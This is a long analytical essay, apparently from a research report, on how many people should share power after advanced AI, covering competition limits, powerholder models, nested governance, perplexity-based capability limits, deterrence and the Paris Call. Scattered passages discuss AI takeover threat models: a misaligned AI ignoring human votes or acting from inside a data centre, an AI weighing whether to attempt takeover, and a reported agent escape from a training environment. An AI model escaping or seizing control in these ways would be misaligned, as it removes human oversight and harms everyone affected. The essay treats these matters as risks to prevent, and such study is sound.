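Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least where power-maximising values are involved. People could ban the creation of AIs with such values, or prevent those AIs from becoming strong enough to outgrow everyone else. They might also restrict space colonisation, reproduction, military power or technological progress. Carlsmith finds these measures frightening and compares them to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

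One danger is tyranny, because an authority that could stop any new rival from growing could also stop people from replacing it. A totalitarian world government might be unusually stable because it would have no competitors to keep up with. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's observation that such a government could avoid all change, which is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten it.

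A less brutal authority could still cause stagnation. Carlsmith compares this to a guild or monopoly that shuts out newcomers and no longer has to improve. Today's moral views are inconsistent and people often fail to live up to them, so freezing those views in place would be a serious loss. On ForeCast, Carlsmith hoped people would keep learning and changing, even in ways that would make them uncomfortable now. Much of this kind of learning has come from open competition between ideas, which the authority's controls could also suppress.

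The authority could also make mistakes. It would have to foresee which small advantages might grow over thousands of years, and notice selection inside companies, cultures and AI systems as well as between states. Some people think this would require control at every level of society, which Carlsmith calls "fractal totalitarianism". He thinks much less might be enough, since today's economies already allow most competition while banning violence and fraud. But someone would still have to decide which values were dangerous. Carlsmith is uneasy about dividing the world into civilisation and its enemies, because many people and companies value growth partly for its own sake. He would prefer to include them in any agreement.

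Limits on competition could make people vulnerable to outsiders. A listener asked what would happen if a civilisation that had limited competition met aliens that had not. Carlsmith accepted that the civilisation would probably lose or have to join a wasteful arms race, but guessed that life is so rare that no aliens are within reach.

The case for control is therefore strongest where the limit is narrow and delaying it would have permanent effects. For example, a rule against launching self-copying probes without wide agreement would leave nearly all ordinary competition unrestricted. People could repeal the rule later, whereas they could not recall probes that had already been launched.

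## What diversity is worth and how many people should share power

Before a world can limit competition, someone has to decide what to limit, whether that is one ruler, a committee or most of humanity. The number of people who share control also affects how good the future is likely to be, even if no AI ever tries to take over. Forethought uses the term "powerholders" for people with a real share of control over the long-term future, and has tried to estimate how many there should be.

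### What people lose when a few decide

In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) compares a single project that reaches AGI first to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its holder power over everyone else and corrupts people who mean to use it well. The essay is deliberately one-sided. Cotton-Barratt accepts that a single project may be unavoidable, or even the best option, but wants whoever chooses it to stay aware of its problems.

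Part of the wrong would remain even if the project behaved well, because countries, companies and individuals would suddenly lose their say and live at its mercy, much as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. Winning people over by argument, or selling them something they want, is a legitimate way to gain influence because they can refuse. A large coalition of countries would be better than one company, but it would still need its citizens' agreement, which would be hard to get in time if AI was improving very quickly.

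Losing political power might not feel like oppression. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described to 80,000 Hours a scenario in which the United States still holds elections, but the parties pick their candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the technology companies running them. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whoever offers the best handouts. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Hadshar thinks people in such a world could be well off and still have a much worse future than they would have had with proper representation.

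Cotton-Barratt also suggests why power corrupts. Most people want some things that are good for others and some that are not. Other people reward them for being considerate and punish them for being selfish. Hiding one's real motives all the time is tiring, so many people find it easier to become a little better than to keep pretending. Someone with enough power escapes this pressure, because nobody can punish them and the people around them stop passing on bad news. They may also have done unethical things to gain power and then convinced themselves that they were justified in doing so.

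On this account, even three competing projects would be much safer than one. Each would have to sell its services at competitive prices, which would strengthen the rest of the world, and each could help punish another that behaved badly. Cotton-Barratt still worries that the three could collude.

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, adds that people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits too. A small group that does not need public support can also do things most people would never accept. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes indefinitely after the dictator dies.

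Rulers can do lasting harm without being cruel, by never questioning their own views. The profile's hypothetical example is a world where the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) recounts an argument by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen that helps explain why variety protects against this. When people care intensely about different things, some of them develop unusual moral ideas. Most of these ideas are mistaken, but a few, such as the early opposition to slavery, turn out to be advances. A ruling group of ten people is unlikely to include anyone with such an idea.

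In *The Advantages of Moral Diversity*, the philosopher Amélie Oksenberg Rorty warns that diversity can also end in chaos and conflict if nothing holds it in check. She proposes common principles that shape people's habits and institutions, even if people disagree about how to interpret the principles.

### The claim that secure power improves rulers

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd argues instead for having very few rulers. One of his reasons is the danger of letting many people invent superweapons. He also thinks that competing for power corrupts people but that holding it securely makes them better.

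Herd argues that circumstances shape how people behave and, over time, who they become. In the past, a king might expect his enemies to torture him and his family if he lost his throne, and his advisers had every reason to flatter him. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would be safe, well informed and too rich to gain anything by exploiting people. Herd believes that most people have more empathy than sadism. Even slight goodwill would be enough for such a ruler to make everyone else rich, since it would cost almost nothing. Herd expects the ruler's values to improve further over decades or centuries of security, honest advice and criticism.

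Herd thinks history shows that dictators caused most suffering through ignorance and greed. One Soviet official promised to triple his region's meat production and had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years. Russian nobles mistreated their serfs mainly for money. The evidence on serfdom is thin, since Herd says everything he knows about it comes from asking AI models. He also acknowledges that no ruler has ever had the kind of security he describes, so we cannot test the claim directly against history.

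Herd puts the risk of a truly horrible ruler at 1–10% for the people most likely to gain control of such an AI, and expects good or very good results otherwise. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how bad the worst case is. Let h be the chance of a horrible ruler. If a good future counts as 1 and a horrible one as −v, the gamble is better than nothing only if

v < (1 − h) / h.

If the risk is 1%, v can be as high as 99, but if it is 10%, v can be only as high as 9. Someone who thinks a permanent reign of torture would be 20 times as bad as a good future would be good should therefore accept the gamble at a 1% risk and refuse it at 10%, the two ends of Herd's range.

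Herd thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, and under the threshold model the difference could be large. If each ruler has a 5% chance of being horrible, the chance that at least three out of five are horrible is only about 0.12%. But this assumes the five are independent, and people who seize power together usually choose each other.

An opponent who exchanged drafts with Herd before publication drew a different lesson from history. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well while his regime in the Congo treated Africans horribly. The same man ruled both, but he had far more power over the Congolese. Herd answered that Leopold wanted their rubber, and that a ruler with superintelligence would not need to take anything from anyone. The opponent replied that the early United States did not need Native Americans' labour either, but this did not protect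 them. A ruler who could create any creatures he liked might not use his resources on people.

They also disagreed about the advice rulers would get from AI. The opponent expected rulers to demand an AI that always agreed with them. Herd thinks a ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember asking, which would make the flattery harder to believe. However, a footnote to the essay concedes that leaders tend to gather flatterers and may well tell their AI to flatter them too.

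A commenter summed up the essay as "the real dictatorship has never been tried" and objected to its idea of goodness. The commenter argued that most people have chances to rob someone weaker and don't take them, and that a ruler who stops hurting people only once he no longer benefits from it has not become good. Herd replied that dividing people into good and evil is too simple, and that for the future to be good on average, the powerful need only have more empathy than sadism.

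Herd thinks people stay decent mainly because they feel safe, while Cotton-Barratt thinks it is mainly because they need other people's approval and cooperation. Absolute power would make a ruler completely safe and remove the need for anyone else, so the ruler should behave well on Herd's theory and badly on Cotton-Barratt's. Everyday life gives Herd's theory only limited support because, as another reader pointed out, many people are already physically safe and still worry about their status. Herd agreed that this could remain a problem, although a ruler who wanted to be admired might try to earn admiration by treating people well.

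Even a kind ruler with centuries to think might settle on the wrong values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues against the view, which it says a surprising number of early readers held, that a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was truly valuable and then pursuing it. People now agree on the importance of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. As technology lets people pursue their final goals more directly, those goals may diverge. Similarly, two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. AI advisers could correct a ruler's factual mistakes, but the ruler's conclusions would still depend on where they started and how they chose to reflect.

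Past moral progress also owed a lot to groups who demanded better treatment. Chickens in factory farms cannot protest, and developers could design digital minds that never complain. A ruler would have to notice wrongs against them without anyone demanding change.

Herd shares many of these doubts. He calls his conclusions too uncertain to bet the future on, and would be undecided between concentrating and spreading power if misaligned AI were not a serious danger. His argument is a reason to think one secure ruler might not be a disaster, but it is much weaker support for the claim that one ruler would be better than several thousand.

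### A model of how many people should share power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) tries to put numbers on the question. It imagines that powerholders bid for the resources of space in an auction, and begins with three kinds of people:

- Bodhisattvas want to fill as much of the universe as possible with many kinds of flourishing beings. The name comes from Buddhism, where a bodhisattva seeks enlightenment for the sake of all beings.
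- Rivals also want distant galaxies, but for an incompatible purpose, such as keeping them untouched or filling them with copies of themselves.
- Easygoers want a good life in or near the Milky Way and care little about what happens elsewhere.

Easygoers push up prices nearby, but distant galaxies stay cheap, so the bodhisattvas and rivals divide those between them. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal resources, the future achieves

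B / (B + R)

of its possible value. It achieves almost nothing if there are no bodhisattvas.

In this model, one bodhisattva among 10,000 easygoers gets all the distant galaxies, and a hundred bodhisattvas could not get more. Choosing fewer powerholders at random makes it more likely that none of them is a bodhisattva, though it does not make them worse on average.

Let p be the proportion of people who are bodhisattvas, q the proportion who are rivals, and N the number of powerholders. The expected value is

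p / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ].

The part in square brackets is the chance that the group contains at least one bodhisattva or rival. The fraction in front is the share that bodhisattvas can expect if it does.

Forethought then adds destroyers, who ruin everything for everyone. A destroyer might trigger vacuum decay, or hold power-maximising values and start a race that burns up most of the galaxies. If one destroyer is enough to reduce the value to zero, and d is the proportion of people who are destroyers, the expected value becomes

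p / (p + q) × [(1 − d)ᴺ − (1 − p − q − d)ᴺ].

The following values assume that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The last column also assumes that one in 100,000 is a destroyer.

| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
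| 15,000 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | Almost 0 |

If some people are destroyers, the value peaks at about 15,000 powerholders. A group of 1,000 probably has no bodhisattva, so a destroyer could ruin little and adding people is almost entirely beneficial. A group of 15,000 probably has one already, so each further person mostly adds to the risk of including a destroyer.

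The best number of powerholders depends less on how common destroyers are than on how common bodhisattvas and rivals are. If destroyers were ten times as common, the best number would fall only to about 5,500, although the value there would be just 0.19. If only one person in 100 million were a destroyer, it would rise to about 50,000. If bodhisattvas and rivals each made up one person in 100, the best number would be fewer than 400.

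The ratio of bodhisattvas to rivals limits the expected value, however many people hold power. If one person in 100 is a rival and one in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, the expected value never rises above 0.01.

Nobody knows how common bodhisattvas are. Forethought multiplies three rough guesses: between 0.1% and 50% of people are committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing good, 10–50% of those would reflect in the right way, and 1–100% of those would start from the right moral intuitions. The result ranges from one person in a million to one in four. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely, the chance of having at least one bodhisattva is about 31% with 100 powerholders, 49% with 1,000, 68% with 10,000, 85% with 100,000 and 98% with a million. Each tenfold increase in powerholders raises the chance by a similar amount until the number approaches a million.

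### Trading for goals that everyone shares

The model depends on most people being easygoers. If most people wanted distant galaxies for their own purposes, bodhisattvas would get very little in the auction. They might do better through moral trade, in which people with different values make a deal that leaves each better off by their own standards.

Suppose two people own a galaxy each, and one cares about pleasure while the other cares about freedom. They could agree to each make their own galaxy a little more like what the other wants. At best, each would get nearly everything they want from two galaxies instead of one, which would nearly double the value for each of them. A hundredfold gain would require a way of life almost ideal by a hundred different standards, and there probably isn't one.

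Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a kind of trade that could achieve far more. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Suppose a million people own a galaxy each. Each person values a galaxy full of copies of themselves 1,000 times as much as a galaxy full of happy civilisations, and doesn't care about copies of anyone else. If they each decide separately, they all make copies of themselves. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies, each worth a thousandth as much to them, and is 1,000 times better off.

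In general, let m be the value of the shared goal to each person, compared with their favourite private one. With N people, the deal is worthwhile if

N × m > 1.

Forethought guesses that m is between one in a million and 1, so adding powerholders makes such deals more likely until about a million people hold power.

In a second example, $100 trillion is available to spend. Someone who spends x dollars on basic needs and y dollars on copies of themselves, in a world that spends g dollars on the shared goal, gets a value of

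√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

| Who controls the money | Basic needs | Copies | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If 10 billion people contribute a dollar each, the extra $10 billion for the shared goal is worth 0.05 to each of them, while a dollar spent on copies is worth only 0.025. With fewer than 5 billion people, spending the dollar on copies would be worth more.

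The middle row shows that spreading power is not enough. Each person would rather keep making copies and let others fund the shared goal. Forethought had hoped that superintelligence would let people solve this problem with voluntary contracts, but found this surprisingly hard. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared goal, so that they had no reason to contribute. A government could solve the problem by taxing everyone and spending the money on what they vote for, but millions of independent states with no common authority probably could not.

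The result also depends on what people want. Some might spend a fixed share of their money on each goal, as people often seem to do today, so a better deal would not change how much they gave. A goal that everyone shares could also turn out to be worthless or cruel.

Forethought mentions one reason even a single ruler might devote resources to shared goals. If the universe is large enough to contain huge numbers of beings who make decisions as the ruler does, then the ruler's choosing a shared goal would be evidence that many of them had probably chosen it too. Spreading power on Earth would then be much less important, but only if the ruler accepted this unusual reason for acting.

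### Where the benefits level off

Powerholders can also improve each other's values by arguing. A dictator may hear only from people who depend on him, whereas even a few dozen equals can tell each other when they are wrong. This works only if they spend time together instead of surrounding themselves with admirers and flattering AIs.

A larger group is more likely to include someone with a rare but important moral insight and the resources to develop it and persuade others. Forethought expects this benefit to level off at about 10,000 powerholders. A group of that size would probably include at least one person who had AIs make the best case for every known value system and invent millions of new ones.

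Forethought's estimates for the different effects are far apart:

| Effect of adding powerholders | Where it levels off |
|---|---|
| Equals who challenge each other | 10–100 |
| Someone with a rare moral insight | About 10,000 |
| At least one bodhisattva | About 1 million |
| Enough people to pay for shared goals | About 1 million |
| Growing risk of a destroyer | About 100 million |

Taking these together, Forethought suggests that the best number of people to share power is between 10,000 and a million. That is between one in 800,000 and one in 8,000 of the people alive today, a tiny share by the standards of any democracy. But Forethought's best guess is that the optimum is higher, because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the tendency of coups and similar methods to put worse people in charge. The models also assume that twice the resources can produce twice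 the value. If extra resources bring less and less benefit, diversity is probably worth more.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* raises another possible reason to share power among more people. It describes a thought experiment in which a genie will turn the whole cosmos into whatever arrangement has the most moral value, and discusses how diverse that arrangement should be. Forethought's model counts diversity only as a means to other things, so anyone who values it for its own sake has a further reason to want more kinds of people in charge.

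The assumption about how different the powerholders are may matter most. Forethought assumes that they differ as much as people picked at random from the world's population, but admits that this is unrealistic, especially for small groups. People who seized power together might all come from the same laboratory or government. If 10,000 powerholders belonged to 100 groups, and everyone within a group had the same values, they would count as only 100 people in the model, and the expected value without destroyers would fall from 0.43 to 0.01. A thousand people chosen by lottery would do much better, at 0.09. A large group of powerholders may therefore have little variety, like a large group of AI models that share their flaws.

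In the model, the only reason to stop adding powerholders is the risk that one of them is a destroyer. Forethought thinks it is fairly unlikely that one person could ruin everything, because the other powerholders would probably see the danger and could demand reliable guarantees before letting anyone leave the solar system. If they could do this, the best number of powerholders would have no upper limit, but if they couldn't, a million would be far too many.

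On either assumption, most of the gain comes from having thousands of powerholders instead of a handful. Forethought therefore considers it more important to prevent coups by small groups than to prevent slower, broader trends such as rising wealth inequality. Cotton-Barratt's objection about consent would still apply with many more powerholders, because even with a million of them, about eight billion people would have no say.

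## Arrangements that combine spread power with common limits

Spreading power does not by itself give people a way to act together, so millions of powerholders can still fail to stop an arms race or pay for something they all want. Several proposals try to solve this without creating a single ruler, by leaving most decisions to separate people and institutions and putting a few under common control. For each proposal, it matters whether it would stop an AI takeover, leave room for different ways of life, and let people correct its mistakes.

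### Rules at several levels

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share fisheries, forests, pastures or irrigation water. She found many that had managed without state regulation or a private owner, some of them for centuries. According to the well-known "tragedy of the commons" argument, such communities will use up what they share unless they have one or the other. One of her cases is the fishers of Alanya, who drew lots for the best fishing spots. Many other communities failed, so she looked for what the lasting ones had in common.

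*When Decentralization Fails*, a Cosmos Institute essay that applies her work to AI, highlights three features. The people who use the resource govern it and bear the consequences. They learn whether the rules work by using the resource, since a farmer waiting for water soon notices a neighbour who takes too much. They also have several methods of catching and stopping cheats, so one method can fail without everyone starting to break the rules.

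Larger systems add further levels. Around Valencia, in eastern Spain, each canal has an association of farmers that divides the water and watches for cheating. The Tribunal de las Aguas, which has met outside the cathedral every Thursday morning for at least five centuries, hears disputes between communities but does not run the canals. Ostrom called such arrangements "nested enterprises".

The Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists, wants to govern AI in a similar way. Cancer specialists learn from using AI what it gets wrong in their field, so their professional bodies should set the rules there. A licensing body could refuse to certify clinics that use unsafe tools, an insurer could charge those clinics more, and a public buyer could reject the tools. National or international bodies would handle only a few problems, such as protecting the weights of leading models from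 theft and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

This leaves a lot of room for different ways of life, because two professions or two countries can adopt opposite rules. It also makes mistakes fairly easy to correct. A hospital that wrongly bans a useful tool can see how patients do at hospitals that use it, and lift the ban. Ostrom similarly argued that cities, regions and countries would learn more about dealing with climate change by acting in parallel than by waiting for a global treaty.

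Nested rules are much weaker against a takeover. A developer needs customers' approval to sell an AI, but a misaligned AI could act from inside the developer's own data centre before anyone had bought it. The Cosmos Institute concedes that no number of these institutions can undo the concentration of frontier development, but hopes they would at least force developers to satisfy many demands that the developers did not set themselves.

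The institutions might also be less independent than they look. If ten of them each independently had a 20% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw, the chance that at least one would notice it would be 89%. If all ten relied on the same AI to assess products, that chance could be little better than 20%.

One reader of the essay objected that Ostrom's communities both consume the resource and want to preserve it, which is not true of everyone who works with AI. Taxi drivers asked to judge driverless cars might call them unsafe to keep their jobs. Insurers fit Ostrom's model better, because an insurer loses customers if it exaggerates the danger and has to pay the claims if it ignores the danger.

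### A few AIs under shared control

In an online discussion of the 80,000 Hours profile on power concentration, a commenter argued for giving other people a say in what the most powerful AI does if only a few actors are going to hold it. Like Herd, the commenter expects superintelligence to make new superweapons easy to design, and thinks restricting the AI itself could be easier than checking every biology laboratory on earth. The commenter expects the United States and China to restrict it anyway, for their own security.

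Someone must still decide who gives those few AIs their goals. The US Congress might vote on them, or an AI might consult digital proxies for individual voters. The commenter thinks most of the danger of a coup would come early, while a handful of officials and executives were building the system, so legislators would need to see inside the project from the start. Another commenter agreed that some concentration is probably necessary, but thought better defences could be an alternative where capabilities were fairly even.

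Shared control can give some of the protection of the threshold model without separate AIs. Suppose five institutions vote on every major order to an AI. Each has an independent 10% chance of supporting a disastrous order, and a 10% chance of opposing a necessary one.

| Votes needed | A disastrous order passes | A necessary order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
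| Five | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority rule does well on both counts, provided the institutions are independent. A president who appointed the heads of three of them would in effect hold three votes.

But the table covers only bad orders from people. Political control protects less well against a misaligned AI than against a dictator, because the AI could ignore the vote. In the threshold model, a single AI with all the power carries the full 10% risk of a takeover, however many institutions supervise it. Three equal AIs with unrelated flaws would reduce that risk to 2.8%.

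It also matters whom the institutions represent. Congress answers to about 4% of the world's people, and might use the AI to impose American preferences on the rest. Voters could correct Congress's mistakes only if elections still had real consequences, and they might not once the state no longer needed people's work or taxes.

Bostrom's 2025 "open global investment" proposal would spread ownership. One or more companies would develop the most advanced AI under government regulation, and people worldwide could buy their shares. Foreign shareholders would gain from the project's success, which might give their governments less reason to sabotage it. The proposal would also be a smaller change than a new world authority, because companies and stock markets already exist.

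However, influence in such a company would depend on how much each person invested. Someone who invested $100 in a company worth $1 trillion would own one ten-billionth of it, and many people have nothing to invest. Shares do not guarantee control either. At OpenAI, a foundation with about a quarter of the shares appoints every director. The host government could also take over the company. Wide ownership would do more to spread the income from AI than to stop a takeover.

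### A common limit on capability

A short list of shared prohibitions would leave people free to do everything else. Possible prohibitions, drawn from Carlsmith's case for limiting competition, include a ban on creating AIs that value power for its own sake. The one AI companies are now discussing is a limit on how capable AI may become.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, asked developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also credit competition with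 helping to prevent a concentration of power. Their plan would keep several developers and hold them all to the same limits.

If everyone observed it, such a limit could protect against a takeover by keeping any one AI from becoming strong enough to defeat all opposition and by letting slower developers catch up. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best ones, so if the leaders waited at the limit for a year, several other developers might match them without the mandated diffusion that Buterin proposes.

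A limit that bound only today's leading developers would stop working once other developers reached it. OpenAI expects models developed around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier. Other developers might take longer than usual to catch up, since part of their progress comes from copying the leaders, but an agreement among a few companies could not hold for long unless governments extended it to the rest.

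People could still use AI below the limit however they liked, so this arrangement leaves plenty of room for different ways of life. A limit that is too strict is easier to correct than one that is too loose. Developers could raise a strict limit later, although new medicines and other benefits would be delayed. If the limit were too loose, a dangerous model might escape before anyone noticed, and people cannot recall an open-weight model once others have copied it.

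### How developers would know they had reached it

Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests basing the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the T tokens that actually come next in a text, its log-perplexity is

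−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T.

A lower log-perplexity score means better prediction. In the past, lower scores have come with new abilities that nobody planned. Pachocki expects more of these as log-perplexity falls to around 0.68–0.7, though he does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain score until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

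Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that this one misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The first and last of these objections are connected. Developers train a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems, writing working code and similar tasks. Perplexity measures only the text prediction. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.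 A company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its models this way, even though reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. It could also use the wait to find better training methods, and then advance quickly once the limit rose.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game such a limit. A developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Because the model would predict ordinary text badly, its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was.

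Even honest scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. This lowers their perplexity. Suppose two models give the same probability to a 1,000-word passage, and the logarithms sum to −1,000 for both. If one model divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 2,000, their scores are 0.8 and 0.5. Dividing by the number of letters instead would remove this difference, though companies would also have to test their models on the same text.

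These are mostly problems with perplexity as a measure, and a limit could combine several measures. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development, and could be one part of a larger agreement. Pachocki also proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity.

Enforcement is further from a solution. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit would be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. Outside inspectors could help with the checking. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with about as much access as its own risk assessors. So far this is one company's plan, and inspectors invited by a company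 may find it hard to report something that would make the company lose its lead.

Publishing scores also has a drawback. Pachocki hesitated to do this because it would show competitors where OpenAI stood, and in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams were safest when nobody knew anyone's capability. Inspectors could avoid some of this danger by announcing only whether each company was below the limit.

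### Deterrence between states

A limit among rival states might hold because each could punish the others for breaking it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the superpowers are already close to this position. If one of them tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, the others would sabotage the project before it was finished, because they would be in danger whether that state kept control of the AI or lost it. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war.

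A rival could begin with spying, then have insiders or hackers quietly sabotage the training. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre itself. Building the data centre deep underground would take years longer and cost several hundred billion dollars, and it would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states that understood this would not try for a monopoly.

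They prefer this to a voluntary moratorium or a single American project modelled on the Manhattan Project. They expect a moratorium to fail because militaries want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that the others had stopped. A single American project would be visible to satellites and would provoke China to sabotage it or escalate.

Whether the threat works depends on how often sabotage would succeed. Let a be the chance that rivals discover a secret project in time, and b the chance that they can then disable it. If nothing else goes wrong, the project succeeds with probability

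p = 1 − a × b.

The calculation for an AI deciding whether to attempt a takeover also applies to a government. With the same invented values, an attempt is worthwhile only if p is above 40%. If a and b are both 80%, p is 36% and the government is deterred. If better secrecy lowers a to 60%, p rises to 52% and the project goes ahead. A fairly small change in secrecy could therefore end the stalemate.

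The line that rivals must not cross is also unclear. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is a single event, companies' handover of AI research to AI systems is gradual, and each step may seem too small to justify an attack. Rivals might also attack by mistake. If there were a 3% chance each year that some state mistook ordinary research for a bid for dominance and struck, the chance of at least one such attack within 20 years would be 46%. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest reducing these dangers by agreeing in advance how states would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see what happens inside them.

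Herd and other critics of relying on deterrence doubt that it would survive the spread of AI. The commenter on the 80,000 Hours profile argues that the threat of mutual destruction has worked so far only because so few actors are powerful, and that with more of them, some would want to use their weapons and others would misjudge their rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* partly accepts this argument, and its plan relies on the superpowers tracking AI chips and protecting model weights so that terrorists and small hostile states never get the most dangerous AI. The result would be a balance of power among a few governments, with everyone else excluded.

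Deterrence might delay superintelligence, giving people more time to solve alignment, but it would not make existing AI any safer. It also requires data centres to stay vulnerable, much as a 1972 treaty limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. A hostile AI could exploit the same weaknesses. Each superpower could still govern itself as it chose, but the arrangement would not help citizens of a repressive one. Governments could renegotiate a stalemate that had lasted too long, but a misread satellite picture could start a war, which they could not undo.

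### How far coordination has come

Heads of government, AI company leaders and researchers met in Paris and online on 9 November 2026 and issued a joint declaration, the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signers and is open for others to join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies.

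| | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | Among others, the United States and China |
| AI developers | Among others, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | Among others, Google and Meta |
| The five largest owners of AI chips | Microsoft | Amazon, Google, Meta, Oracle |

Two of the leading developers have signed, but neither of the governments that could compel the rest has. Four of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power have not signed either.

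The developers who signed promised to disclose their models' known risks and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to have ways of shutting down any model within their control, even during training. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. The signers want to share warnings about serious incidents, but they agreed only to explore whether a formal mechanism for cooperation would help. Verification is among the urgent priorities in the Dutch text but not in the Canadian one.

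The Paris Call contains no limit on capability, no deadline and no penalty. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the agreement is too weak. The Paris Call's promises about testing and warnings could still help people notice a takeover attempt early, and any coalition against a takeover would need that early notice.

Other efforts are at an earlier stage. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Al Jazeera reports that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. No international body yet exists that could slow AI development if necessary, though Altman and Pachocki called for one in June, according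 to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

The clearest examples of restraint have come from companies acting alone. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, and said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Pachocki wrote that month that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then published their perplexity scores within two weeks of each other, without any treaty. Sharing a graph is far easier than giving up a lead, but each company revealed information it would normally have kept from its rivals.

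### Whether a central authority would hand power back

Some people who want power to end up widely spread would concentrate it first, until the most dangerous period is over. Marxists and anarchists disagreed about a similar strategy in the nineteenth century. Marxists wanted workers to seize the state and use it to transform society, after which the state would wither away. Anarchists such as Pierre-Joseph Proudhon and Peter Kropotkin replied that concentrated power always perpetuates itself, and that a workers' state would only create a new ruling class. The Cosmos Institute thinks the history of communism suggests the anarchists were partly right. It also thinks Marx had a good answer to Proudhon, that if a kind of production requires centralisation, changing its owners cannot decentralise it. Training a leading AI model in a huge data centre may require such centralisation.

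Barak is close to the anarchists on this question. He argues on Windows on Theory that people have to make the distribution of power part of how they build and deploy AI. The commenter on the 80,000 Hours profile replies, in effect, that spreading power is just as hard to reverse, because nobody can remove powerful models once they are public. Even if good defences are possible, installing them everywhere takes time, and until then someone has to keep the most dangerous AI from spreading.

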